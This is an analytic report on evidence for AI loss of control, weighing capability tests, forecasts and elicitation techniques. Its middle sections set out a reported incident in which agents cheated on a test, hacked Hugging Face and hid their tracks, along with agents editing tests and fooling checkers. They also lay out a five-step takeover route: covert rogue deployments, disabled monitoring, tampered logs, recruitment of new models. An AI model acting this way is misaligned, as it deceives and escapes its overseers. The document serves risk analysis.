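Robustness matters because the chance of failure grows with each step in a plan. An agent that succeeds at each step 90% of the time will complete a ten-step plan only about 35% of the time. That figure is too low for ordinary tasks, where an agent can notice a mistake and try again. It is more realistic when people are watching, because they might shut the agent down after a single failed step.

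A broader review of 19 studies, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), found limited evidence in both directions and rated loss of control "weakly plausible". The rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of losing control. The two available studies on self-replication pointed in opposite directions. The overall rating was weak mainly because the experiments were artificial, not because they showed that models lacked the abilities. Uuk and colleagues add that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities under realistic conditions. The lack of strong evidence is therefore only modestly reassuring.

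### Which gaps have closed

Later tests make it possible to update Baum's comparison, though they vary a great deal in what they measure.

For hacking, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports on the institute's simulated computer network, Zero Energy. The network has stronger security controls than the institute's earlier simulation of a small company, and its designers did not deliberately include a way in.

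METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 for intelligence amplification before its release. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) is relevant to technology research. In this pilot, METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight working hours to make a program for training AI models run faster.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) addresses economic productivity by testing six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also included tasks that required judgement. Its results, described in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), are some of the best recent evidence on strategizing,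 though the tasks do not test it directly.

| Capability | Models of 2023–24, according to Baum | Models of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improved themselves only in narrow subjects | METR, November: Claude Mythos 5.2 probably cannot fully automate AI research |
| Strategizing | Failed basic planning tests | Newsroom America, November: METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful |
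| Social manipulation | Could deceive people, but often missed the point | Bengio and colleagues, February: AI-written content can influence people as effectively as human writing in experiments |
| Hacking | Helped people but did not carry out attacks alone | AISI, December: two models broke into Zero Energy without human help |
| Technology research | Assisted human scientists | METR, November: people using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match eight hours' work with Opus 4.6 |
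| Economic productivity | Useful to some workers, but poorly suited to running an economy | Hong, November: none of six models met Epoch's standard for an employee |

The gap has closed the most in hacking. Baum was reassured mainly because models were tools for human hackers and could not carry out whole operations alone. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows what they can do, not what a member of the public could get them to do. Breaking into one simulated network is also much easier than keeping control of the world's computers while their owners fight back.

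AI's role in research has also changed considerably. The METR pilot measured people working with AI, so it cannot show that a model could lead a research programme. In mathematics, however, models have found important proofs on their own, so they are no longer only assistants. Newsroom America also reports on a METR study suggesting that AI might have doubled the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. That is much closer to the situation Baum said would be a bigger concern, although a model that speeds up research still depends on the people it works with.

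Strategizing remains the most important gap. Models can now solve long planning puzzles with fixed rules, so Baum's original evidence is out of date. But their attempts at designing evaluations, which requires deciding what is worth measuring and anticipating how a test could go wrong, were no use to METR's staff. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This poor judgement on open-ended work is a reason to doubt that they could direct a long campaign against people, although a model could fail at both tasks and still be dangerous, since neither involves outwitting an opponent.

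The other two capabilities show less sign of a decisive change. Writing persuasively is only part of social manipulation, which might also require a system to deceive its supervisors for months. No model met the employee standard in Hong's test, but a company can hand over part of someone's job without replacing them entirely, so falling short of that standard offers less protection against a gradual takeover.

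### How long "not yet" lasts

The main weakness of this view is that its conclusions become outdated, as soon happened with the half-hour programming tasks of the February 2026 assessment. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November, GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The comparison exaggerates the change, since METR's time horizons usually require success only half the time, but the increase is still large.

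Published conclusions can also be based on older models than their publication dates suggest. In August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* repeated that current capabilities were insufficient for loss of control, citing the International AI Safety Report. That report's evidence on self-replication included results for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, models released in 2024 and early 2025. The review by Uuk and colleagues came out in October 2026 but covers models only up to mid-2025. Its findings could be correct for those models even if newer ones are dangerous.

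Specialists who test the newest models have the same difficulty. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved "for a lot longer". Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) also reports that the speed of progress surprised the institute.

Developers and outside testers can examine each new model to check whether it still lacks the ability to take over or cause a catastrophe, as Barnes proposed in 2023. This works only if they can finish before the next model arrives and their tests are hard enough to reveal what the model being tested can do. Kinniment and colleagues report that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

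Baum anticipated part of the problem and advised governments to watch for increases in the capabilities on the list. If warning signs appeared, they could take stronger measures, such as halting further development until they had resolved the danger. Baum did not think the models of 2024 justified the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for a worldwide moratorium enforced, if necessary, by airstrikes on data centres, partly because this might increase the risk of nuclear war. That risk remains, but Baum also argued that models were nowhere near being able to take over. It is harder to be confident of that about models that can break into a well-defended network on their own.

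## The view that only a small gain is missing

The most alarmed writers have usually warned about the next models, not the current ones. In 2023 they based this warning on how little anyone knew about what a more powerful model would do. By 2026 they could also point to an attack that AI agents had carried out.

### The step after GPT-4

In March 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month, for at least six months. It asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". It did not suggest that GPT-4 was such a mind, and it recommended that researchers concentrate on making existing systems safer and more accurate.

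The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, confirmed in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) that people could go on using the systems already on the market. It worried that AI systems were growing more powerful and that "we don’t know their upper bound". It expected AI that could match the best people at almost any task to arrive sooner than many thought, but conceded that this might be wrong.

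More than 30,000 people had signed the letter by September, according to the institute's press release, *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023). The signatories held different views of the danger. Aaronson, in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, noted that many of those he knew probably agreed about little else. Marcus, for example, signed, and in 2026 he still doubted that a takeover was near.

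Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. Yudkowsky (2023), in *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, predicted that if anyone built an AI system much smarter than people under conditions like those of the time, the most likely result was that everyone on Earth would die. He argued that nobody could calculate in advance where the danger began, so a laboratory might "cross critical lines without noticing", and nobody would survive to learn from the mistake. He did not say that GPT-4 was much smarter than people or that its successor would be. But he reasoned that if any step might be fatal and nobody could tell which, the only safe policy was to stop. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs and a cap on the computing power used in training. The cap would fall over time because better methods let developers build equally capable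 models with less computing power.

Developers carried on, and have since released models far more capable than GPT-4 without a takeover. That counts against anyone who expected the very next step to be fatal, but it is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's argument about uncertainty. If each of five new generations had carried a 5% risk of disaster, the chance of getting through all five would still have been about 77%. However, an argument from ignorance cannot show that the missing gain is small, because it applies equally well whether the dangerous model is one step away or twenty.

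### A botnet across the internet

In 2023, Amodei thought a pause made little sense because he could not see what companies would do with the extra time. He compared studying the alignment of the weak models of that time (whether they reliably did what their developers intended) to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

Two developments had changed Amodei's mind by September 2026. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. And in July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody had asked them to attack it. The damage was small, but Amodei argues that a more capable group of agents that behaved just as badly could have caused a catastrophe, and that such a group might exist within 6 to 12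 months, between March and September 2027.

He fears that such a swarm could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet". A botnet is a network of computers that an attacker has hijacked and controls remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge, and a persistent one would survive attempts to remove it. Criminals use botnets to send spam or to flood websites with traffic until they crash.

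Amodei puts the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. This is an enormous loss, but less than 1% of the more than $100 trillion of goods and services the world produces each year. The figure is surprisingly low for an attack on the entire internet, given how much of the economy depends on it. Controlling the internet's computers would also not amount to controlling the world, because people would still command armies and run governments, and they could disconnect infected machines, though at great cost. Amodei does expect the damage to keep growing if models become more powerful without better safeguards, but he gives no date for anything beyond the botnet.

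His remedy also suggests he thinks some gain is still missing. He wants companies to slow AI development without halting it, and he believes an extra year or two before models reach "critical levels of capability" could greatly reduce the danger. That would make little sense if he thought models had already reached those levels.

The campaign group PauseAI goes further in *Anthropic has just built an AI that could take down the internet*, arguing that Claude Mythos Preview would pose a credible risk of "civilisational catastrophe" if Anthropic released it openly. On this view, the model is already capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and only restricted access prevents one. This claim concerns catastrophe, not takeover.

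### Cotra's route to takeover

Ajeya Cotra, who studies loss-of-control risks at METR, was one of three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack. In August 2026 she wrote that the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes her outline of how AI could get from there to takeover, and she gave more detail in a Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*. Her route has five steps.

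1. Agents set up a covert rogue deployment inside an AI company. With an employee's permissions, they could start new agents that no human knew about and switch off the monitoring. Cotra imagines 100, 1,000 or maybe 10,000 of them, using too little of the company's computing power for anyone to notice easily.
2. The rogue agents compromise the company's oversight. They could tamper with logs and security tools, or mislead the AI systems that staff use to investigate problems.
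3. They draw in newer models. Companies train new ones every few weeks, and the agents could send each one instructions for joining them or alter its training data to make it loyal. More capable recruits would make the deployment larger and harder to remove.
4. They gain control of the company. Its staff keep handing work to AI systems in order to move faster, until the compromised systems run its operations and the development of future models.
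5. They seize hard power, such as military force. By this time, governments and armed forces depend on the company's systems.

The agents could start a rogue deployment without initially aiming to rule the world. Those in the July attack were trying to cheat on their test, and each had a limited budget for its task. Cotra thinks that if one of them had found an easy way to launch more agents, it would probably have told the others, and they would have started a rogue deployment to help with the cheating. In the part of the incident she studied, they lacked the necessary permissions. Agents in a deployment that began this way might later start working to keep it running.

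Cotra's phrase "more than 50% of the way" refers to a distance, not a probability. She judged that the July attack was more than halfway from the misbehaviour publicly known six months earlier to a takeover. A typical case at that time was a single agent that edited a test so that it would pass, or opened a file of answers it was not supposed to see. In July, more than a thousand agents worked together for days and tried to cover their tracks. Cotra was describing an impression, and nobody has a scale for measuring that distance.

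The comparison also mostly concerns how agents are inclined to behave, while Amodei's argument imagines the same bad behaviour from more capable agents. Cotra lists the number of agents involved, how well they cooperate, how ambitious and long-lasting their aims are, and how much they deceive. She argues that another jump of the same size in these respects could lead agents to try very hard to maintain a hidden deployment. She also expects capabilities to improve quickly. If she is right, a change in behaviour alone could bring a takeover considerably closer.

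Her six-month forecast covers only the first step. She thinks that by about the end of February 2027, the most advanced agents will likely be capable of setting up a covert deployment inside an AI company, unless security improves dramatically. She told the Dwarkesh Podcast that agents might already be able to do this, since nobody has good upper limits on what these systems can do. Agents that can set up a covert deployment may not do so. She calls the later steps plausible but gives no date for them.

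All five steps have to succeed, so someone could accept Cotra's forecast for the first one and still think a takeover unlikely.

### Getting from computers to physical power

In response to Cotra's post, one reader listed ways AI systems might physically defeat people, including advanced nanotechnology, an army of robots, a biological weapon and nuclear war. The reader pointed out that most of these would not be available within six months.

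Cotra answers that people would build an army and put AI in charge of it, so the agents would not have to build one themselves. She expects countries to need AI strategists and AI-controlled drones to stay competitive, and later robots for manufacturing and construction. A swarm that already controlled the company behind those systems could wait until countries were using them.

Christiano, who led the organisation that tested GPT-4 for takeover ability, described a similar danger in 2023. He put the chance of an AI takeover that killed many or most people at 10 to 20%, according to *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’* (Bove, 2023). He thought the most likely route was that people would first have "deployed a lot of A.I. everywhere". Yann LeCun, who then directed AI research at Meta, called it "utterly impossible" for AI to develop uncontrollable abilities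 overnight. His objection does not apply to Christiano's route or Cotra's, since neither depends on anything happening overnight.

This is a reasonable answer, but it makes the last step depend on decisions people have not yet made. The first step may need only a small gain, but the last requires large changes outside the AI companies. Armed forces would have to hand over far more control than they have so far, and factories would need much better robots. Patel, who conducted the interview and shares many of Cotra's worries, thinks widespread robotics might not arrive until later in the 2030s or the 2040s.

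The third step depends on how fast AI improves. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) disputes that self-improving software will lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system. Patel suspects that rapid self-improvement may not begin in earnest until the 2030s. Cotra is also unsure about the timing, but argues that a hidden deployment could wait and recruit new models at whatever pace companies produced them. She concedes that a slower pace would give people more chances to find the deployment.

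### Whether people would notice

In July, agents that had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters were so conspicuous that the company's security staff quickly shut them down. A group that behaved like this could not stay hidden for months.

Cotra calls the agents' lack of interest in people one of the most comforting facts about the incident, but she doubts it will last. The agents had read a research paper about their test and concluded that a program would check their work, so they put great effort into fooling it. If the paper had said that people would check, Cotra thinks the agents would probably have made equally ambitious plans to fool them. They might, for example, have read the staff's office chat on Slack to find out whether anyone was suspicious. She argues that this is not obviously harder than what they did. The same models can already write poems and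 give advice about family problems, so they have a fairly sophisticated understanding of people.

This is plausible, but nobody has tested it. OpenAI shut down the main model involved, and Cotra's team could not rerun the test with different instructions to see whether the agents would have hidden from people.

Some critics think the solution is much simpler. A commenter in the LessWrong website discussion *OpenAI model hacks into HuggingFace during cybersecurity* argued that OpenAI could have run its tests on computers cut off from the internet, at small to moderate cost. The commenter wrote that current models could not "magically break out" by methods that people cannot conceive of. The blogger Scott Alexander objects to this use of "magic". In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, he recalls people saying that AI would be dangerous only if somebody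 could magically get billions of dollars' worth of computing power, which companies then obtained by ordinary means.

Alexander rightly warns against treating obstacles as permanent, but his reply does not show that agents could escape from a properly isolated computer. The commenter is probably right about tests. But Cotra's route involves agents that do a company's everyday research, and isolating them is much less practical because they need access to the company's code, its computers and sometimes its new models.

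Outsiders might also never hear about an attack that stayed inside a company. In *Anthropic isn't talking in that much detail in public*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the public knows about OpenAI's internal failures only because the agents happened to hack another company. *Thoughts on the recent OpenAI hack* makes a similar point and adds that OpenAI probably felt forced to disclose the incident after Hugging Face went public about it.

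The volume of activity inside a company could hide a rogue deployment. Cotra's team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the agents' records, and she said they would have had little protection if it had lied. AI agents often make careless mistakes, so staff who found a strange error in an investigation might not suspect sabotage. Patel suggested that models built independently of one another might be more likely to report each other's misconduct. Cotra doubted that open models, which anyone can download, could keep the most advanced systems in check, because the open models would be much less capable.

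Patel also considered whether the July agents might already have set up a lasting deployment inside OpenAI. He wrote that the public evidence was consistent with this but that he doubted it, because "we’d see the fires from space by now". That is a good reason to rule out a reckless deployment, but not a patient one, which would avoid causing such obvious damage.

### How much one incident can show

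Cotra's estimate compares the July attack with what people knew six months earlier. Two points are not enough to establish a trend, and the next six months might bring a smaller jump or none. Martin Alderson, cited by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), also observed that the target, Hugging Face, is especially exposed because its business involves running untrusted models and code for other people. Success there does not show that agents could break into a better-protected company and stay hidden.

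Amodei says that incidents similar to the July attack, but less severe, have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Willison (2026) reported in September that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a software distribution service, in May. According to Platformer, a study by Britain's AI Security Institute found that every model it tested tried to cheat at least some of the time. These cases make it hard to dismiss the July behaviour as a freak event, but they do not show that such behaviour will get worse at the rate Cotra fears.

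Some of the causes may be fixable. Many of the July agents had been given impossible tasks, and Cotra thinks this contributed more to their behaviour than the fact that the tasks involved hacking. She wants companies to stop training models on tasks that reward cheating. Keeping those tasks and punishing the cheating that companies catch could teach models to hide it better. OpenAI has announced changes to its testing and monitoring. Cotra supports such steps but doubts that they will be enough, because competition pushes companies to cut corners.

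### Who benefits from the alarm

AI companies can gain from dramatic claims about their own products, since a warning that the next model could seize the internet also advertises how powerful it is. New safety rules might also protect the leading companies from smaller rivals that could not afford to follow them. Alderson, commenting on the July attack, asked whether it was a real runaway agent or "a very bad marketing stunt". Platformer reports that investors dismissed talk of a slowdown as regulatory capture, in which the leading companies try to shape the rules in their own favour. Stratechery, a technology newsletter, called Amodei's proposal unrealistic and "mostly geared to political control of AI".

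This is a good reason not to take Amodei's timetable on trust. It is a weaker objection to the evidence about the attack, which embarrassed OpenAI. The company had no legal duty to publish so much detail, and it let outside researchers examine its records. Amodei has also promised that Anthropic will give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so they can check its safety practices and report incidents. If Anthropic keeps that promise, outsiders will be better able to check whether his warnings are exaggerated.

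Cotra does not work for an AI company, although METR depends on such companies for access to their systems. She has said that the safety measures she recommends would not solve the problem, which she would be unlikely to say if she were promoting METR's services. Her forecast for the first step is specific enough to test if companies let outsiders look for rogue deployments and publish what they find.

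## How much ability better prompting and tools can bring out

As Barnes noted about GPT-4, a finished model can become more capable as people build better tools for it, so a model that seemed harmless before release might become dangerous later. Researchers call ability that nobody has yet drawn out of a model untapped capability or a capability overhang. Tests before release are a fair guide to what current models will ever do only if those models have little untapped capability. If they have a lot, a reassuring result may mean only that the testers did not try hard enough.

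### Why a harmless model might become dangerous

Showing that a model can do something is much easier than showing that it can't. A model that breaks into a test computer clearly has the ability, but one that fails may have it too if the testers worded the task badly, left out a useful tool or stopped too early. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, add that standard tests measure average performance over many tasks, and testers don't have time to help an agent past a captcha or a crashed server hundreds of times. Someone assessing danger needs to know the best an agent can do when such obstacles don't stop it. Scores can also overstate ability, because developers can train on tasks that are precise enough to score automatically.

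Developers don't know everything a new model can do. In March 2023, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that neither OpenAI nor its partners "have a clue as to the true extent of GPT-4's capability surface" (quoted in Willison, 2023). He expected people to discover it together over the following years. Until then, nobody would know the full range of harm the model could do.

Programmers have kept finding ways to get more out of models after training. In the week of GPT-4's release, Max H (2023) pointed out in *Gradual takeoff, fast failure* that a fairly simple program, or scaffold, could chain several calls to a language model into a system much more capable than the model alone. Gains from better scaffolds would add to gains from better models. *The Agency Overhang*, an essay from the same spring, argued that GPT-4 was already better than people at some quick mental tasks but poor at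 carrying out long plans, and that a good scaffold might make up for this weakness. GPT-5 might pose little risk alone but be dangerous in a powerful scaffold, so the essay concluded that testing it without one would not show that it was safe.

### Why the untapped part might be small

Baum thought in 2024 that language models were unlikely to have undiscovered abilities, because they had already received so much attention. Millions of people use these models, and anyone who found a prompt that turned an ordinary chatbot into an excellent strategist would stand to make a lot of money.

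Prompting is also limited by what the model learned in training. Lu and colleagues argued that many seemingly new abilities came from examples and instructions that helped a model use existing skills. Better wording cannot make a model recall a fact that its weights don't contain. This argument is good for prompts but weaker for tools, since a search engine can supply the missing fact.

GPT-4 is the best test of the warnings from 2023, because people have had more than three years to find better prompts and tools for it. METR ran it as an agent with tools and estimated its time horizon at about four minutes. The agents that now work for days run on newer models. Scaffolds turned language models into useful agents, as *The Agency Overhang* predicted, but nobody appears to have made a dangerous agent out of GPT-4.

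However, the public can miss some of a model's abilities. Most users want help with letters or code and have no reason to look for dangerous abilities. Safeguards often block those who do look, so they learn little about what the model could have done. Few people can spend millions of dollars on one problem. Companies also now replace their best models within months, which leaves much less time to explore each one.

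### How the techniques work

The easiest technique is to write a better prompt. A few solved examples show the model what kind of answer the user wants. Asking it to reason step by step also helps, because a model does a limited amount of calculation for each token. A model that answers a word problem immediately must do all the arithmetic before it writes the first digit, whereas writing out the steps lets it use each intermediate result in the next step. Developers now train models to reason this way without a special prompt, so asking for it helps less than it once did.

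*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed this and many other techniques, some of which gave models tools. Toolformer, a model that could use a calculator, a search engine and a calendar, beat GPT-3 on tests of mathematics, facts and dates, although GPT-3 had about 26 times as many weights.

Some scaffolds also help a model search for a solution. In one called LATS, the model tries an action, such as writing and running code, and estimates how promising the result is. If the result looks poor, it goes back and tries something else. With LATS, GPT-3.5 did better on a set of programming problems than GPT-4 did with ordinary prompting, though this took about 80 times the usual amount of computation.

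Letting a model try many times also helps, unless its chance of success is zero. If a model solves a problem once in every 100 attempts, and the attempts are independent, then 100 attempts give it a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). But a person or a program has to recognise the right answer. In one method, the model writes 100 solutions to a mathematics problem, and a copy of the model trained to judge solutions picks the best.

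An agent can instead spend the same computing time on one long attempt, in which it checks its work and recovers from mistakes. When the record of its work grows too long for the model to read at once, the scaffold replaces the older parts with a summary.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, though far less than the original training. Toolformer needed fine-tuning to learn to use tools. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% of the original training cost, and sometimes less than 0.01%. They estimate that the computing for training GPT-4 cost around $50 million, so fine-tuning at those rates would cost less than $500,000, and sometimes less than $5,000. Many more people can afford that than can afford to train a leading model, provided they have access to the weights or a fine-tuning service.

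### Converting a technique into training compute

A tool that improves a model's arithmetic is hard to compare with a prompt that improves its common sense. Davidson and colleagues therefore ask how much more computing power, or compute, training would have needed to produce the same improvement. Suppose a model trained with compute C scores p on a test, and a new technique raises its score to p*. If a model without the technique would need training compute C′ to reach p*, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

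Step-by-step prompting of Google's PaLM is an example. Google trained versions of PaLM with 62 billion and 540 billion weights, both on 780 billion tokens. Training takes roughly 6 × weights × tokens calculations, or about 2.9 × 10²³ for the smaller version and 2.5 × 10²⁴ for the larger one. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, step-by-step prompting raised the smaller version's score by more than switching to the larger version would have. The compute-equivalent gain was therefore at least 2.5 × 10²⁴ / 2.9 × 10²³, or about 9.

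| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running the model, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | More than 26 on one set of language tests, lower on others | 5 to 50 times |
| Step-by-step reasoning | More than 9 on many tests | 10 times |
| Toolformer's tools | More than 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; none on translation | Same |
| LATS scaffold | More than 10 on one programming test | About 80 times |
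| Choosing the best of 100 solutions | More than 26 on one mathematics test | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | More than 3,900 at following instructions; none on many other language tests | Same |

Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues studied had a gain above 5, and many were above 20, but each gain applies only to particular tests. Fine-tuning did not make GPT-3 as good in general as a model with 3,900 times the training compute, for example. Davidson and colleagues also relied on other researchers' experiments, and when they checked step-by-step prompting on some more recent models, they found smaller gains. They could not tell how large the gain would be from combining several techniques. The measure also doesn't work for tasks that a model cannot attempt at all without the technique, such as operating laboratory equipment, and some of the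 most worrying new abilities could be of that kind.

### What METR added to GPT-4

Developers have usually brought out a good deal of a model's ability before anyone else can use it. In 2024, METR compared how much OpenAI's post-training had improved GPT-4 as an agent with how much METR could improve it further.

The researchers tested agents on 195 moderately difficult tasks. The agents had to repair faulty servers, copy a simple online game, answer hard science questions and, in one group of tasks, keep a program running while another program tried to shut it down. The researchers first put the raw version of GPT-4, which had learned to predict text but not to follow instructions, in a basic scaffold that could run commands. They then put two later versions from OpenAI in the same scaffold.

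METR then kept OpenAI's June 2023 version of the model and improved the scaffold by changing the format of the prompts and adding tools for browsing, editing files and reading images. In the most elaborate scaffold, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a copy that METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings chose the best.

The raw model succeeded at 5% of the tasks and OpenAI's June 2023 version at 30%. OpenAI's training had added about as much as METR gained by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the best scaffold. METR's improvements raised the success rate from 30% to 38%, an increase too small to rule out chance. AutoGPT, a scaffold that attracted a lot of attention in 2023, did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model.

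This supports the view that outsiders can add only a little to a model that its developer has already trained well as an agent. METR called the evidence tentative and expected "substantial headroom" to remain. Its staff had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so they may have exaggerated the effect of OpenAI's training, and they could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's limited public service. The tasks were also mostly harmless. OpenAI had good commercial reasons to improve GPT-4's programming and question answering, but no similar reason to improve its ability to evade capture, so outsiders might have been able to bring out more of that ability.

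### Larger computing budgets

METR's agents could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, and by that point more tokens had stopped helping. This was typical at the time. Older models tended to lose track of a long hacking task or fail to recover from errors, so a larger budget mostly increased the cost without improving the results. AISI found that this began to change in November 2025, and that recent models can make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger.

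AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested how well seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 could attack two simulated networks, a company's and an industrial plant's. Each tenfold increase in computing time added roughly the same amount of progress, and AISI saw no sign of a plateau.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated models' time horizons, meaning the length of hacking task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the best models' time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. AISI had measured time horizons doubling every 4.7 months at the smaller budget, so this sevenfold increase is equivalent to about 13 months of progress.

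AISI also found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in line with how long the task takes a person. A one-minute task uses thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions, and a one-week task billions. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which is a problem when the concern is long campaigns. In one AISI simulation of an attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens.

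Outside hacking, the results vary much more. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five standard tests, giving them far more tokens than usual and letting them submit new answers repeatedly.

| Test | Subject | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget, in tokens | Average gain, in percentage points |
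|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Tasks on a computer's command line | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

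The FrontierMath figure is rough because it comes from only 12 problems. Scores on the two software tests rose little, partly because their usual budgets were already large. That doesn't explain HealthBench, where a more than 600-fold increase in budget had almost no effect. AISI thinks extra computing time helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying out an attack, and an agent that gives medical advice has no such check.

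When McFadyen and colleagues told models after each answer on Humanity's Last Exam whether it was right, repeated attempts roughly doubled the average score. Without that feedback, repeated attempts raised it by 39%, even though a question counted as solved if any answer was right. Hackers usually get such feedback quickly, but somebody planning a long deception may not.

More computing time may also fail to improve an agent's strategy. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) examined agents tasked with improving other AI models through further training. When the goal was to improve a model's school mathematics, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the agents' token budget. On harder tests, extra tokens soon stopped helping. Agents used them to refine the approach they had started with, but did not find a better one.

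That ceiling may not last. AISI found that newer models gain more from a large token budget than older ones do, so tests with small budgets increasingly understate what the best models can do. For models released over the previous year, time horizons in hacking grew about 60% faster when AISI measured them with 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million.

### What a team of agents adds

In September 2026, OpenAI used far more computing time than any of these tests on a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. For roughly 90 years, nobody had known whether a smooth flow could break down under these equations. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 agents working together proved that it can. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the model the agents ran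 on as internal.

The agents needed 88 hours, according to OpenAI's account, which Willison (2026) quotes in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. That is about 100 years of agent time if all 10,000 worked throughout. They exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, at least 1,300 times the largest budget that McFadyen and colleagues considered for a single attempt. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the internal model costs to run, but the tokens would have cost about $6.5 million at the public price that Willison used for GPT-6 Astra.

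It is hard to say how much of this success came from having a team, because the model and the scale were both new. OpenAI launched the effort partly because of a "step change in performance" in its internal model. OpenAI had also heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, which suggested that a solution might be within reach. Separating the team's contribution from that of the model and the budget would require a run in which one agent had the same model and a similar amount of computing time.

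The rumours turned out to be about Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. They had worked on related problems for almost a year with Claude and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, before a breakthrough in August. OpenAI denies seeing their work, but says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. The pair's progress suggests that experts who work with a model for months can get much more out of it than a standard test would, though the experts also contribute their own ideas.

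Anthropic's two computer-checked proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem allow a somewhat closer comparison. In the first, described in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), dozens of agents proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in 11 days. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, explains that early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic fixed this by moving them to a better scaffold, Prove2Me, which kept a shared map of the statements that still needed proofs, and the agents then succeeded.

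For the second proof, in November, Anthropic used 1,000 agents, without Prove2Me or the researcher who had directed the first project. One agent led the other 999, and they shared their work through an ordinary database and a standard system for storing code. They finished in 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast as the first project, and used a third as many tokens.

But they also had a newer model, an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, and a head start. Anthropic gave them a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence outline of the route and 47 smaller results from the first project. A larger team can explain the speed, but not why the work took fewer tokens. The experiment suggests that a special scaffold may lose its value quickly, since two months later a newer model could do the work with general tools.

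Many agents are more useful if they can build on each other's work. When McFadyen and colleagues divided a fixed budget among ten separate attempts, the share of questions solved on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, however, three of the newest models did slightly worse with the budget divided than with a single long attempt. The mathematics teams could instead split a proof into parts, solve them separately and let a computer check each one.

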